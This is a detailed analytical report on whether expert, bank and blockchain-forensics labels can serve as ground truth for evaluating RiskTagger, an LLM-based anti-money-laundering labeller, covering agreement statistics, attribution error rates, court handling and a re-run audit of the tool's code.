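In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on 6 of 10 items, but alpha is only 0.095. For RiskTagger, alpha is almost identical to kappa, at 0.77 on the four ratings and 0.68 when only High counts as suspicious.

A version of alpha for ordered ratings gives 0.90, but the way it measures distance suits this task poorly. It treats two ratings as far apart if many items have those ratings or ratings in between. Few accounts are High or Medium and many are Low or None, so confusing Low with None counts ten times as much as confusing High with Medium, even though the second mistake matters more when tracing stolen money.

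RiskTagger's experts were also its authors, and neither alpha nor the other statistics can correct for that. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that coders with a vested interest in a study's outcome can inflate agreement.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a label such as "substantial agreement". Most of these labels come from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. They introduced these ranges to help discuss their multiple sclerosis example and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

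McHugh thinks the bands are too generous for health care and considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. McHugh argues that when two raters disagree on 20 percent of items, 20 percent of the data must be wrong, because only one rater can be right. But both raters can be wrong even when they agree, and also when they disagree, since there are four possible ratings. The concern about lenient standards is sensible, but the argument doesn't justify a cutoff of 0.60 or any other value.

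According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Krippendorff recommends rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and generally accepting data with an alpha of 0.800 or more. The guide recommends a stricter threshold when a mistake could endanger someone's life. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also says that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

RiskTagger's kappa of 0.77 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but only "moderate" on McHugh's. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents the two scales side by side. If Krippendorff's thresholds are applied to kappa, 0.77 is usable but falls short of reliable. Using the formula McHugh gives, the confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.86, so the sample is too small to show which band the kappa belongs in, even on a single scale. When only High counts as suspicious,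 the interval is 0.46 to 0.89.

Changing the statistic can also make the same ratings look better. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are "moderate" and "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the scale's labels to AC1, because AC1 and kappa aren't comparable. With those labels, RiskTagger's AC1 of 0.91 would be "almost perfect", even though RiskTagger missed 7 of 17 High accounts.

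Researchers who train language software similarly tend to trust labels with a score of 0.8 and tolerate 0.67. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta argue that the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount. They show that machine learning can cope with quite unreliable labels if the errors are random. If the errors follow a pattern, the trained system learns it too, and its test scores look better than they should. RiskTagger's errors do seem to follow a pattern, so a detector trained on its labels could also learn to underrate single-path accounts.

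## How reliable are the experts and the bank records?

The calculations so far used the experts' ratings as the standard. RiskTagger's experts were two blockchain specialists, but someone testing a labeller on bank data would compare it with the bank's past decisions or with the judgement of anti-money-laundering staff. Both are often wrong about whether laundering took place, and nobody knows their exact error rates.

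### What each bank label records

*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives the example of a US bank where a transaction passes through three levels of staff, the first outsourced, before the bank files a report. The case may then go to a financial intelligence unit, the police and a court. A dataset's labels can come from any of these steps.

| Label | What it records | Weakness as a label for laundering |
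|---|---|---|
| No alert | No rule or model flagged the activity | Nobody looked |
| Alert closed | An analyst saw too little reason to go further | The review may have been brief or too early |
| Report filed | The bank suspected a crime or couldn't rule one out | Suspicion requires little evidence |
| Report used by police | The report helped an investigation | The crime may not be laundering |
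| Conviction | A court found the offence proved | Few cases get this far, so its absence means little |

The threshold for filing a report also depends on the country. According to the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), Dutch banks must report when they cannot reasonably exclude the risk of laundering, and the intelligence unit then decides which reports are suspicious. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, explains in its 2019 report that the courts there define suspicion as thinking there is a possibility "which is more than fanciful". The suspicion doesn't have to rest on reasonable grounds.

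Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) collected figures for EU countries in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* The annual number of reports per 100,000 people ranged from fewer than 4 to more than 2,300. Crime rates are unlikely to differ that much, so a "reported" label from one country may mean something quite different from the same label in another.

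### Transactions that nobody investigated

Most transactions never get a human label, and datasets usually count them as legitimate. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) gives unusually clear figures for this, although its data come from an insurer, where a launderer might insure a stolen car and then claim for damage to it. Fremtind, the Norwegian insurer, settles 99.9 percent of claims without an investigation.

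The dataset of Fremtind claims had 148 labelled "laundering", meaning that Fremtind refused to pay and reported the customer to the authorities. About 2.5 million others were labelled "legitimate" because nobody had investigated them. If one in 10,000 of those involved laundering, the "legitimate" group would contain 250 laundering claims, more than the 148 labelled as such, and a model that flagged them would be marked wrong each time.

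The 148 positive labels are uncertain too. One case had strong evidence, because the electronic identifier in a damaged sports car matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed for about $90,000 of goods that seemed unaffordable on their income, and the investigator decided not to ask for bank statements that might have settled the question. Public court records show no prosecution for laundering from any of the 148 cases.

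Alerts that an analyst investigated but didn't report are harder to classify. They are better negative examples than transactions nobody reviewed, but something triggered each alert, so these accounts are probably more likely than average to involve laundering. Goldar and colleagues had a similar group of 1,800 claims that staff investigated for fraud and closed for lack of evidence. They trained one model with only the laundering claims as positives, and another that also counted 1,582 confirmed fraud claims and the 1,800 closed claims as positives.

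They then checked how many of the laundering claims each model ranked among its most suspicious 2 to 6 percent. The first model caught 53 percent and the second 65 percent. The closed cases and the fraud cases were included together, so the result doesn't isolate the value of either. But it suggests that developers shouldn't automatically label a closed investigation "innocent".

Bank data may also have this problem. Goldar and colleagues say that models typically learn to predict reports because court-confirmed laundering is so rare, and they cite a 2020 study of bank transactions by Jullum and others as an example. A model trained this way learns what the bank's staff would report, including their mistakes.

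A label can also come too early. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. Analysts who used it said that some flagged accounts had no bad transactions at first but often showed some within a few weeks. An analyst who closed an alert on the first day would have labelled an account "clear" even if it showed bad transactions later.

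### Why banks may report too much

A bank risks a large fine for missing a launderer but much less for reporting an innocent customer. In the UK, failing to report a suspicion can be a crime. In Italy, banks face no formal penalty for reporting too much (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*).

The title refers to an economic model by Takáts, in which the threat of fines leads banks to file so many low-value reports that the authorities struggle to find the useful ones. Bank staff told Jensen and colleagues that they call the low-value reports "defensive reports".

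The Law Commission checked the quality of suspicious activity reports in the UK by reading a sample. The sample included 536 "authorised disclosures", in which a business asks for consent to handle property it suspects is criminal, according to *Suspicious Activity Reports*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The Law Gazette reports that 15 percent of such disclosures did not meet the legal threshold of suspicion and that 47.6 percent showed no objective grounds for suspicion.

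The 15 percent are mistakes even by the law's low standard. Many of the 47.6 percent may have been legally proper, since the law does not require objective grounds, but they would still make poor positive examples in a dataset. Authorised disclosures made up only about 5 percent of UK reports in 2017–18, so the rates for ordinary reports could differ.

The Italian evidence is harder to interpret. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied what happened after Italy began asking banks in 2009 to use more of their own judgement. The financial intelligence unit dismissed 7.5 percent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7 percent in 2009, which fits the idea that banks had started to over-report. But the rate fell to 4 percent in 2011, which the researchers attribute to a new computer system at the unit. If a computer system can change the dismissal rate that much, the rate doesn't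 measure only the banks' mistakes.

The analysis also assumes that the unit never makes mistakes, and it includes no data on launderers that banks missed. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer from a theoretical model that banks missed fewer. They also cite a 2019 study by Gara and others, which found that the number of Italian reports increased without any loss of quality.

### What happened to 882,185 reports

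*What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) traces what happened to Italian reports after they were filed. Between 2009 and 2020, Italy's Economic Crime Police analysed 882,185 reports and archived 47.6 percent as irrelevant before any investigation. (This happens to be the same percentage as the Law Commission's.) About 1 report in 19 helped an investigation already under way, and about 1 in 100 led to new criminal proceedings.

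Aziani and Nazzari found that nearly nine in ten of the new proceedings concerned offences other than laundering, such as fraud, tax crime and loansharking. The reports can still be right. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, from a bank's perspective, practically any dealing with criminal money counts as laundering. A bank that reports a fraudster's account has probably done its job, even if the prosecutor charges only the fraud. But a researcher who used laundering charges as the label would mark that report as a false alarm.

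The police's labels seem to depend on their workload. In 2012, they analysed 17,245 reports and considered 71 percent relevant. In 2017, they analysed 147,436 and considered only 19 percent relevant. Banks may have sent worse reports, or the police may have had less time for each one, and Aziani and Nazzari can't tell which.

Reports also seem to miss a lot of laundering. Only about 15 percent of the Economic Crime Police's laundering investigations from 2010 to 2014 began with a report. In the others, the bank may have had no report on file.

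Convictions are rare, which limits their use as an alternative standard. In Jensen and colleagues' data, the EU averaged 231 reports and about one conviction per 100,000 people a year. Countries with more reports had more convictions. But when Jensen and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general upward trend, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. So a rise in reports doesn't seem to be good evidence that banks are finding more launderers, though a shortage of prosecutors could produce the same pattern.

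### How well experts judge a case

An evaluator who doesn't trust the records could ask experts to review the cases again. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) tested how well that works. The participants were 80 bank staff who worked on anti-money laundering, with an average of 6.7 years' experience, and 75 business postgraduates with no experience in the field.

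Each participant read 12 short descriptions of customers, based on real cases. Six of the cases had ended in a conviction for money laundering and six had not. Participants said whether they saw suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, then rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.1 percent | 51.2 percent |
| Average confidence | 69 percent | 70 percent |
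| Said "yes" when there was a conviction | 66 percent | 69 percent |
| Said "yes" when there was no conviction | 66 percent | 67 percent |

The last three rows are calculations from the paper's figures. Tossing a coin would have been about as accurate. The novices' small lead could easily be chance, but the experts clearly didn't do better. They said "yes" equally often whether or not the case had ended in a conviction. More than 85 percent of them were overconfident, and when they were completely certain, they were right only about 65 percent of the time.

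In one case, a student deposited about $2,200 in small notes three times a month for two months, and became rude when a bank teller asked about her job. There was no conviction, but 79 percent of the experts answered "yes".

The experiment doesn't show that bank analysts are no better than chance at their daily work. It used the trial outcome as the right answer, and Ogbeide and colleagues accept that a verdict doesn't establish guilt with certainty. The question also combined whether the activity was suspicious with whether it might lead to a conviction. An expert could reasonably find the student suspicious, and a bank could properly report her, even though no conviction followed.

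The cases were probably also harder than usual. All 12 were based on real cases related to laundering, while most alerts at a bank have an innocent explanation that an analyst can find by checking documents or contacting the customer. With only 12 cases, a different selection could have given quite different results. Still, years of experience made no measurable difference, which is a bad sign. Ogbeide and colleagues think this may be because analysts seldom find out what happened to the customers they reported, so they have little chance to learn from mistakes.

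The experiment was part of a doctoral project that also included a poll of 1,497 practitioners and interviews with nine. Ogbeide (2023) concludes in the thesis, *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment*, that practitioners mostly rely on their organisation's procedures or legal requirements when they form a judgement. If so, two analysts at the same bank and a language model with the bank's checklist in its prompt may all agree because they follow the same checklist, whether or not it is right.

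### Nobody seems to have measured how often analysts agree

The 84 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two experts agreed with each other, which the RiskTagger paper doesn't report. There also appears to be no published figure for how often bank analysts agree when judging the same alerts. A bank could produce one without much difficulty by giving two analysts the same few hundred past alerts, hiding the original decisions from both, and counting how often they agree.

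*Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports, comes close to providing the data needed to measure how much experts agree. Six experienced investigators independently rated each draft for accuracy and time saved. But the published results average the six scores, so readers can't see how much the investigators differed. The investigators were also rating the quality of drafts, not deciding whether a customer was suspicious.

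A rough calculation from the share of experts who answered "yes" in each case of the 2023 experiment suggests that two experts picked at random would agree about 56 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 55 percent, so kappa is only about 0.03. Analysts almost certainly agree more than that on routine alerts, where many of the answers are obvious. But the calculation shows that experienced staff can disagree badly on difficult cases, where reliable answers matter most for an evaluation.

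### What agreement with a fallible expert implies

Suppose a labeller gave yes-or-no labels to 1,000 accounts and agreed with an expert on 840 of them, and the expert labelled 900 correctly. How many did the labeller get right?

The limits from the ten-account example put the answer between 740 and 940. Where it falls depends on how many of the expert's 100 mistakes the labeller repeated. Each shared mistake lowers the total by two, because one of the agreements is now wrong and the labeller corrects one fewer of the expert's mistakes. If *x* is the number of shared mistakes, the labeller is right about 940 − 2*x* accounts:

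| Expert's mistakes that the labeller repeats | Labeller's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 94 percent |
| 7.5 of 100 | 92.5 percent |
| 50 of 100 | 84 percent |
| 100 of 100 | 74 percent |

The second row is what happens on average if the errors are independent, meaning that the labeller is no more likely to be wrong where the expert is wrong than anywhere else. If *m* is the labeller's accuracy and *e* is the expert's, both are right on a share *me* of the accounts and both are wrong on a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*). These add up to the agreement rate, *a*. Solving for *m* gives

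*m* = (*a* + *e* − 1) / (2*e* − 1) = (0.84 + 0.90 − 1) / (1.80 − 1) = 0.925

With independent errors, then, the labeller would be more accurate than the expert.

The 90 percent is only an assumption, and none of the studies above provides a figure to replace it. The next table shows how much depends on it:

| Expert's accuracy | Labeller's accuracy if errors are independent | Full possible range |
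|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 84 percent | 84 percent |
| 95 percent | 88 percent | 79 to 89 percent |
| 90 percent | 92.5 percent | 74 to 94 percent |
| 85 percent | 99 percent | 69 to 99 percent |
| 80 percent | impossible | 64 to 96 percent |
| 70 percent | impossible | 54 to 86 percent |

In the middle column, the less accurate the expert is, the more accurate the labeller seems to be. If the expert is right 84 percent of the time, the labeller would have to be perfect. If the expert is less accurate than that, no labeller with independent errors could agree with the expert 84 percent of the time. So if the expert is right only 80 percent of the time, the two must be making some of the same mistakes.

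The formula doesn't apply directly to RiskTagger's 84.1 percent, because that figure is for four ratings, and two labellers can then disagree and both be wrong. Counting only High as suspicious reduces the four ratings to two, and RiskTagger then agreed with its experts on 93 percent of the accounts. If the experts were right 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, agreement would average at most 90 percent. So either the experts were more accurate than that, or RiskTagger made some of the same mistakes, or the extra three points were luck, which is possible with only 113 accounts.

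The experts' and the labeller's errors are unlikely to be independent, because some accounts are hard for everyone and because experts and language models learn from the same lists of warning signs. RiskTagger's prompt, for example, was based on the Financial Action Task Force's lists. A model using such a list might well find the student with the small notes suspicious, as most of the experts did. The 92.5 percent figure is therefore probably too optimistic. If the labeller repeats more than half of the expert's mistakes, its accuracy is below 84 percent.

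The expert's overall accuracy could also be misleading, because an expert who clears nearly everyone scores well when launderers are rare. An evaluator would need the expert's accuracy on launderers and on innocent customers separately. The evaluator can try to estimate these rates without ground truth by using a statistical model, but this requires an assumption about shared mistakes. Directly measuring how often mistakes are shared requires cases where the truth is known.

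## How accurate are blockchain investigators' labels?

When police seize a criminal service's servers, they sometimes find a list of the addresses it used. Bank data rarely includes ground truth like this. Researchers can use the list to directly test one type of forensic label, the claim that an address belongs to a particular service. In the best test so far, these claims were almost always right, but many of the services' addresses had no label.

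### How an address gets its name

Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic sell these attributions. US law enforcement agencies pay them millions of dollars a year, according to Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022). Analysts start by clustering, which means using rules of thumb called heuristics to group addresses that seem to have the same owner.

The oldest heuristic, "co-spending", groups addresses that fund the same transaction. Suppose bitcoin address A holds 2 bitcoin and address B holds 3, and someone pays 4 by drawing on both in one transaction. Spending from an address requires its private key, which works like a password, so one person probably controls both. If a later transaction draws on both B and address C, C joins the cluster too. Software can repeat this step across the whole ledger and build clusters of many thousands of addresses.

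Analysts use other heuristics to identify the change from a payment. The payer in the example put in 5 bitcoin to pay 4, so about 1 bitcoin comes back, often to a new address. The ledger shows both outgoing amounts but doesn't record which is the change. Analysts guess from clues, such as which address has never appeared before. A wrong guess puts the shopkeeper's address in the customer's cluster, along with every address it has ever co-spent with.

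*How to Peel a Million* (Kappos et al., 2022) evaluates change heuristics by their false discovery rate, the share of a heuristic's links that are wrong. Even at a low rate, errors can accumulate because investigators follow change through many transactions in a row. If 1 percent of links were wrong, independently of each other, a chain of 50 links would have about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

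Large services also leave a "fingerprint" in their transactions, as Schwinger (2024) explains in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*. Their software may build every transaction in the same unusual way, for example with a particular data size or a particular setting for the earliest time the network can accept it. Analysts learn the pattern by making test transactions with addresses they know belong to the service, then search the ledger for other transactions that match.

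A cluster's name comes from evidence outside the ledger, such as a test purchase, a data leak, a court document or addresses shared by an exchange. One identified address is enough to name the whole cluster, so one wrong link can label a stranger's addresses as belonging to a criminal service.

Analysts may then extend suspicion to addresses that sent money to the cluster or received money from it. This inference is much weaker, because co-spending is evidence about who controls an address, while a payment from a darknet market shows only that the recipient dealt with the market, perhaps unknowingly.

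Co-spending can fail too. In a CoinJoin, several people combine their payments into one transaction so that outsiders can't match senders to recipients. Each participant signs for their own coins without sharing a key. An analyst who mistakes a CoinJoin for an ordinary payment will treat all the participants as one owner. *Tumbling Down the Stairs* (2025) names Wasabi Wallet, which has stopped offering the service, and JoinMarket as the best-known CoinJoin tools.

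The heuristic also works only on blockchains built like Bitcoin. An ordinary Ethereum transfer has one sending address, so there is no second address to link it to. RiskTagger traced the Bybit money on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and its experts relied on Etherscan tags. The error rates below come from bitcoin services, so they don't apply to those tags.

### A test on three seized services

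The best evidence on accuracy comes from Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*. They compared Chainalysis's attributions with ground-truth data from BestMixer, a mixing service, and from Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, two darknet marketplaces. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the results for each service:

| Service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis found | False-positive rate |
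|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Hansa Market | 79 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Wall Street Market | 95 percent | 0.11 percent |

The middle column shows recall, which Lubbertsen and colleagues call accuracy. Their exact figures range from 24.54 to 94.85 percent, and they conclude that Chainalysis provides a reliable lower bound. An address labelled as BestMixer's very probably belonged to the mixer, but an address without that label could also have belonged to it, since three in four of the mixer's addresses lacked the label.

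Marrinan reads the false-positive rates as meaning that at least 99.85 percent of what was in the tool was right, which would make them false discovery rates. A false-positive rate more often means the share of all outside addresses that get a wrong label. There are so many outside addresses that wrong labels on 0.15 percent of them could easily outnumber the right labels. Marrinan's reading is much more plausible for a tool that police use every day, but anyone who reuses the figures should check what the researchers divided by.

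Before designing the test, Lubbertsen and colleagues interviewed law enforcement staff about how they trace money. They then compared the attributions with the seized data in three ways: how many addresses overlapped, how much of the money flow the attributed addresses covered, and what role each address played in the service. An investigator following a payment needs labels on the addresses it went through, so a tool could miss thousands of rarely used addresses and still be useful. Missing the busy ones would matter more, even if the tool found most addresses.

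Some of the difference between the services probably comes from what they did. BestMixer's business was hiding where money went, so its addresses were likely harder to link. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that high coverage depends on attributing certain key addresses, which clustering helps to explain. When a service sweeps thousands of customer deposits together, co-spending links their addresses, so identifying one identifies them all. Analysts have more to find if the service keeps its funds in separate groups, because they miss every address in any group they don't identify.

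Coverage also changes over time, so a downloaded set of labels can go out of date. According to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later. Much of the increase came from groups such as vendors operating through Huione, which provided laundering services. A researcher who treated every unlabelled address as innocent in early 2024 would have mislabelled many of these groups' addresses.

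Three services are too few to predict how well Chainalysis would do on a fourth. The figures shouldn't be applied to other companies' labels either, because Lubbertsen and colleagues also found it hard to generalise when they added another provider.

### Had the vendor already seen the answers?

Police had seized all three services years before the study, and cryptocurrency-tracing companies knew them well. MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), a republished article whose writers had contributed to a court brief criticising such tools, calls this "in-sample" testing. Developers may have built and adjusted their heuristics using these services. The tools could do worse on services that nobody has seized yet, which are usually the ones investigators want to know about.

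The objection is good, particularly for Wall Street Market. Deuber and colleagues say that cryptocurrency analysis played a key role in its seizure, so investigators had studied its payments closely before anyone tested the labels. The false-positive rates might also be too low, since a vendor could have corrected its mistakes after the seizures. But Chainalysis found only a quarter of BestMixer's addresses, so it can't simply have copied the seized list into its database. Testing a snapshot of its labels from before each seizure would resolve much of the uncertainty.

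Chainalysis doesn't appear to have published a reply to the objection. Its public account of the study, *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study* (Moen, 2025), emphasised the best result, a true positive rate of "up to 94.85%". Marrinan defends the company on the missing addresses, saying that forensic firms hold data that they don't show in the product but can use to help investigators. That may be true, but a researcher who has only the product's labels can't use that data.

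*Hazy Transparency* also includes its own test of the co-spend heuristic. The researchers took transactions from ten pools of Tornado Cash, an Ethereum mixer where users pay into a common account and withdraw later. They rewrote runs of deposits and withdrawals as if they were bitcoin CoinJoins, then applied the heuristic. Because they had written the conversion, they knew which addresses belonged to the mixer and which to its users.

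In every pool, the heuristic wrongly included at least 7 percent of outside addresses and missed at least 18 percent of the mixer's own. In four pools, both error rates were above 50 percent. Random labelling would have done better, because its two error rates add up to 100 percent on average.

This result is weak evidence of how often Chainalysis is wrong in practice. As the writers acknowledge, the test used a bare version of the heuristic on transactions designed to break its main assumption. Real tracing software can try to recognise CoinJoins and leave them out. Still, as the writers also point out, an investigator looking at an unfamiliar service may not know whether co-spending works for that kind of service.

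### The Elliptic datasets

Researchers training or testing a detector usually can't publish a vendor's full database, so many use a dataset Elliptic released in 2019. It contains 203,769 bitcoin transactions, connected by 234,355 payment flows. Elliptic labelled a transaction "illicit" or "licit" based on its sender, such as a ransomware group or an exchange. Most transactions have neither label and count as "unknown" (Li and Laux, 2026, *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*).

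"Unknown" here means Elliptic hadn't identified the transaction as either licit or illicit. A researcher can drop these transactions, but that removes much of the network and leaves the cases that were easiest to identify. Counting them as licit would be worse if Elliptic's coverage resembles Chainalysis's coverage of BestMixer. Li and Laux keep the unknown addresses in the network but leave them out of training, then use the trained model to estimate how risky each one is, without treating those estimates as ground truth.

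Elliptic++, an extension that Elmougy and Liu published in 2023, adds more than 822,000 wallet addresses. It labels a wallet illicit if the wallet took part in any illicit transaction. This rule catches criminals whose payments are mostly ordinary, but it also catches people whom criminals paid, such as a freelancer who unknowingly did one job for a scammer. RiskTagger's experts reasoned similarly when they raised five accounts to Low because of tiny or zero-value transfers with tagged thieves.

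The rule also makes wallets with many transactions more likely to be wrongly marked illicit. Suppose 1 in 1,000 legitimate transactions, at random, were mislabelled "illicit". A wallet with ten legitimate transactions would have a 1 percent chance of being wrongly marked illicit, while a wallet with 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance.

Paths that look like money laundering can mislead in the same way. Li and Laux describe a 2017 study in which Ranshous and colleagues examined bitcoin that left an exchange, passed through addresses with no exchange label, and then reached an exchange again. A classifier that used only the structure of the transactions identified about half of the addresses in the middle as exchanges, compared with 18 percent of ordinary unlabelled addresses. Many of these paths were probably exchanges moving their own money.

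The same study shows how incomplete labels can distort a test. Another version of the classifier, which also used features calculated from the known exchange labels, scored 0.997 on labelled data, where 1 is perfect. The purely structural version scored 0.82. But the higher-scoring version identified only about 1 percent of the addresses in the middle as exchanges, because it had learned to depend on labels that those addresses didn't have.

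Li and Laux, citing Safar and colleagues (2026), describe a further problem with the Elliptic data. Some of the information supplied about each transaction draws on later events or on addresses that appear repeatedly. A detector can therefore score well partly by recognising addresses it has already seen, even if every label is right.

### How a US court handled the missing error rate

A US court examined the reliability of Chainalysis's labels in *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog and laundering about $400 million. Their experts used Chainalysis's tracing software, Reactor, to link more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog (Money Laundering News, *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial*, 2024).

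The defence asked the judge, Randolph Moss, to exclude this evidence because Reactor had no known error rate and nobody had peer reviewed it. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges consider error rates and peer review when deciding whether a jury may hear an expert. The official notes to the 2023 version of the evidence rule say that a judge should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire has pointed out that the notes also allow for cases where no estimate is available.

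Fortune (2024) reported that Jonelle Still, a defence expert from Chainalysis's rival CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees the industry. She agreed that co-spending was highly reliable but called Reactor's fingerprint heuristic error-prone. Moss gave that criticism little weight because CipherTrace was developing its own version of the heuristic.

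Moss accepted that Chainalysis did not collect error rates centrally, but in February 2024 ruled that the jury could hear the evidence. The prosecution had offered several substitutes for an error rate:

- A cooperating defendant in another matter had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146 percent of them correct.
- The FBI had made undercover transactions with Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had four of them.
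- An FBI analyst said that exchanges' records, obtained by subpoena, consistently matched Reactor's attributions.
- A Chainalysis witness did not know of a single false positive.

The 99.9146 percent figure is equivalent to one mistake in 1,171 addresses. At that rate, about 770 of Bitcoin Fog's 900,000 addresses would be wrong, though the rate may not be the same for a different cluster. The figure is impressive, but it measures only precision, because the review covered addresses that the software had already clustered and not those it had missed.

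The undercover transactions do test recall, but the result of four out of five (80 percent) has a 95 percent confidence interval from 38 to 96 percent, so it is consistent with both good and bad coverage. The subpoenas test attributions to exchanges, which keep customer records and answer legal requests. Illicit services generally do neither, so subpoenas are of little use for checking attributions to them. Testimony from a witness who knows of no false positives is reassuring only if somebody has looked for them in a way that would find them.

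This is all consistent with the ruling, because Moss had to decide only whether the evidence was more likely than not reliable enough for a jury to hear, and the defence could still challenge it at trial. Money Laundering News also lists evidence that didn't depend on Reactor, including forum posts, internet addresses and material found in Sterlingov's possession. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington later upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

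Reference labels in an AI evaluation aren't tested by cross-examination, and there is usually no other evidence about the same address. A court's decision to admit Chainalysis's attributions therefore doesn't establish that they are good enough to serve as an answer key.

### Black-box studies and "inconclusive" answers

Other forensic fields measure error rates with black-box studies. To test firearms examiners, researchers fire cartridges from known guns and give the examiners pairs of spent casings. The examiners say whether each pair came from the same gun or different guns, or call it inconclusive. The studies are called "black-box" because the researchers score only whether the answers are right and ignore how the examiners reached them.

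*Ghost Clusters* also relied on researchers who knew the correct labels, but it tested a company's stored labels. A black-box study of investigators would give them addresses from a newly seized server, mixed with addresses from elsewhere, before the vendors had seen the list. Each investigator would work alone with the usual tools. The study would measure their accuracy and how often they agree with each other, neither of which the RiskTagger comparison measures.

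The researchers would still have to decide how to count "inconclusive" answers, which forensic scientists have argued about for years. Some casings carry too few marks for anyone to tell whether they match, so "inconclusive" can be the right answer. But if it never counts against examiners, they can lower their error rates by giving that answer for every hard pair.

RiskTagger's Medium ratings raise the same problem. The table compares results for the 17 accounts that RiskTagger's experts rated High with those of a hypothetical examiner who judges 100 pairs of casings from different guns. The examiner correctly says "different" for 40 pairs, wrongly says "same" for 2, and calls 58 inconclusive.

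| How to count "inconclusive" or Medium | Examiner's error rate | RiskTagger's recall on High accounts |
|---|---|---|
| As a mistake | 60 of 100 (60 percent) | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |
| Leave it out | 2 of 42 (5 percent) | 10 of 10 (100 percent) |
| As correct | 2 of 100 (2 percent) | 17 of 17 (100 percent) |

RiskTagger rated the other seven High accounts Medium, so excluding its Medium ratings makes its recall perfect without changing any label. Counting these seven ratings as mistakes is fairer for RiskTagger's purpose, because the trace stops at a Medium account. Counting them as correct is more reasonable if a person would review every Medium account.

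An examiner who answers "inconclusive" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question, but RiskTagger's prompt doesn't define Medium, so that rating could mean strong evidence of minor involvement or weak evidence of serious involvement. A separate "can't tell" option would distinguish these two meanings.

Courts sometimes deal with uncertainty by limiting what an expert may claim. In *U.S. v. Green* (2024), the court let a firearms examiner say that casings were consistent with having come from a particular gun, but not that the comparison gave "extremely strong support" for it. Blockchain labels could have similar limits. A label such as "co-spent with a known BestMixer address" describes the evidence, so a later user can judge it. The label "illicit" doesn't show whether it rests on shared control, a guess about which address received the change, or a single payment.

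## Does the language model decide the label?

In a labelling system, ordinary code selects the records that go into the prompt and turns the language model's answer into a label, and other detectors may supply risk scores. High agreement with experts could come from any of these parts rather than the language model. If a label comes from a fixed rule or another detector's score, it will be wrong wherever that rule or score is wrong, even if the model's written reasons are convincing.

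Chaughule and colleagues re-ran RiskTagger's released code for their November 2026 audit, *Who Makes the Decision?*, then studied a more complicated system in much more detail.

### Re-running RiskTagger

RiskTagger's model rates addresses High, Medium, Low or None. The released code then labels every address rated High, Medium or Low as 1, so an address rated Low gets the same label as the thief's own. The code drops addresses rated None and gives the label 0 only to addresses that a fixed rule skips.

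Chaughule and colleagues ran the code on 20 addresses attributed to the Bybit hack and 20 presumed innocent. The rating changed for 21 of the 40 addresses when they repeated the run with identical inputs, and also for 21 when they inserted high-risk tags into the input. The final label changed for at most 1 of the 20 addresses in each group.

The stable final label doesn't show that the reasoning is stable, because changing a rating from High to Low can't affect the label. The tags may not have had any effect, since ratings changed just as often when the inputs stayed the same. It would help to know whether the ratings mostly rose after the tags were added, but the audit doesn't report this.

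These results are limited because the sample was small and the audit used a local Llama model with 8 billion parameters instead of Qwen3-Max, which may be more consistent. Qwen3-Max would need to be more consistent for the 84.1 percent figure to be repeatable. Suppose the audit ran each address twice. The 19 addresses with the same rating both times could each produce two matches with an expert's rating, but the 21 with different ratings could each produce only one. The two runs could therefore produce at most 19 × 2 + 21 = 59 matches out of 80, an average of 74 percent.

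The ratings also determine how far the trace goes, because RiskTagger continues only from accounts rated High. If each High account had a 90 percent chance of getting the same rating again, a second run would have only a 35 percent chance of retracing a path through ten of them. Two runs could therefore produce datasets containing different accounts.

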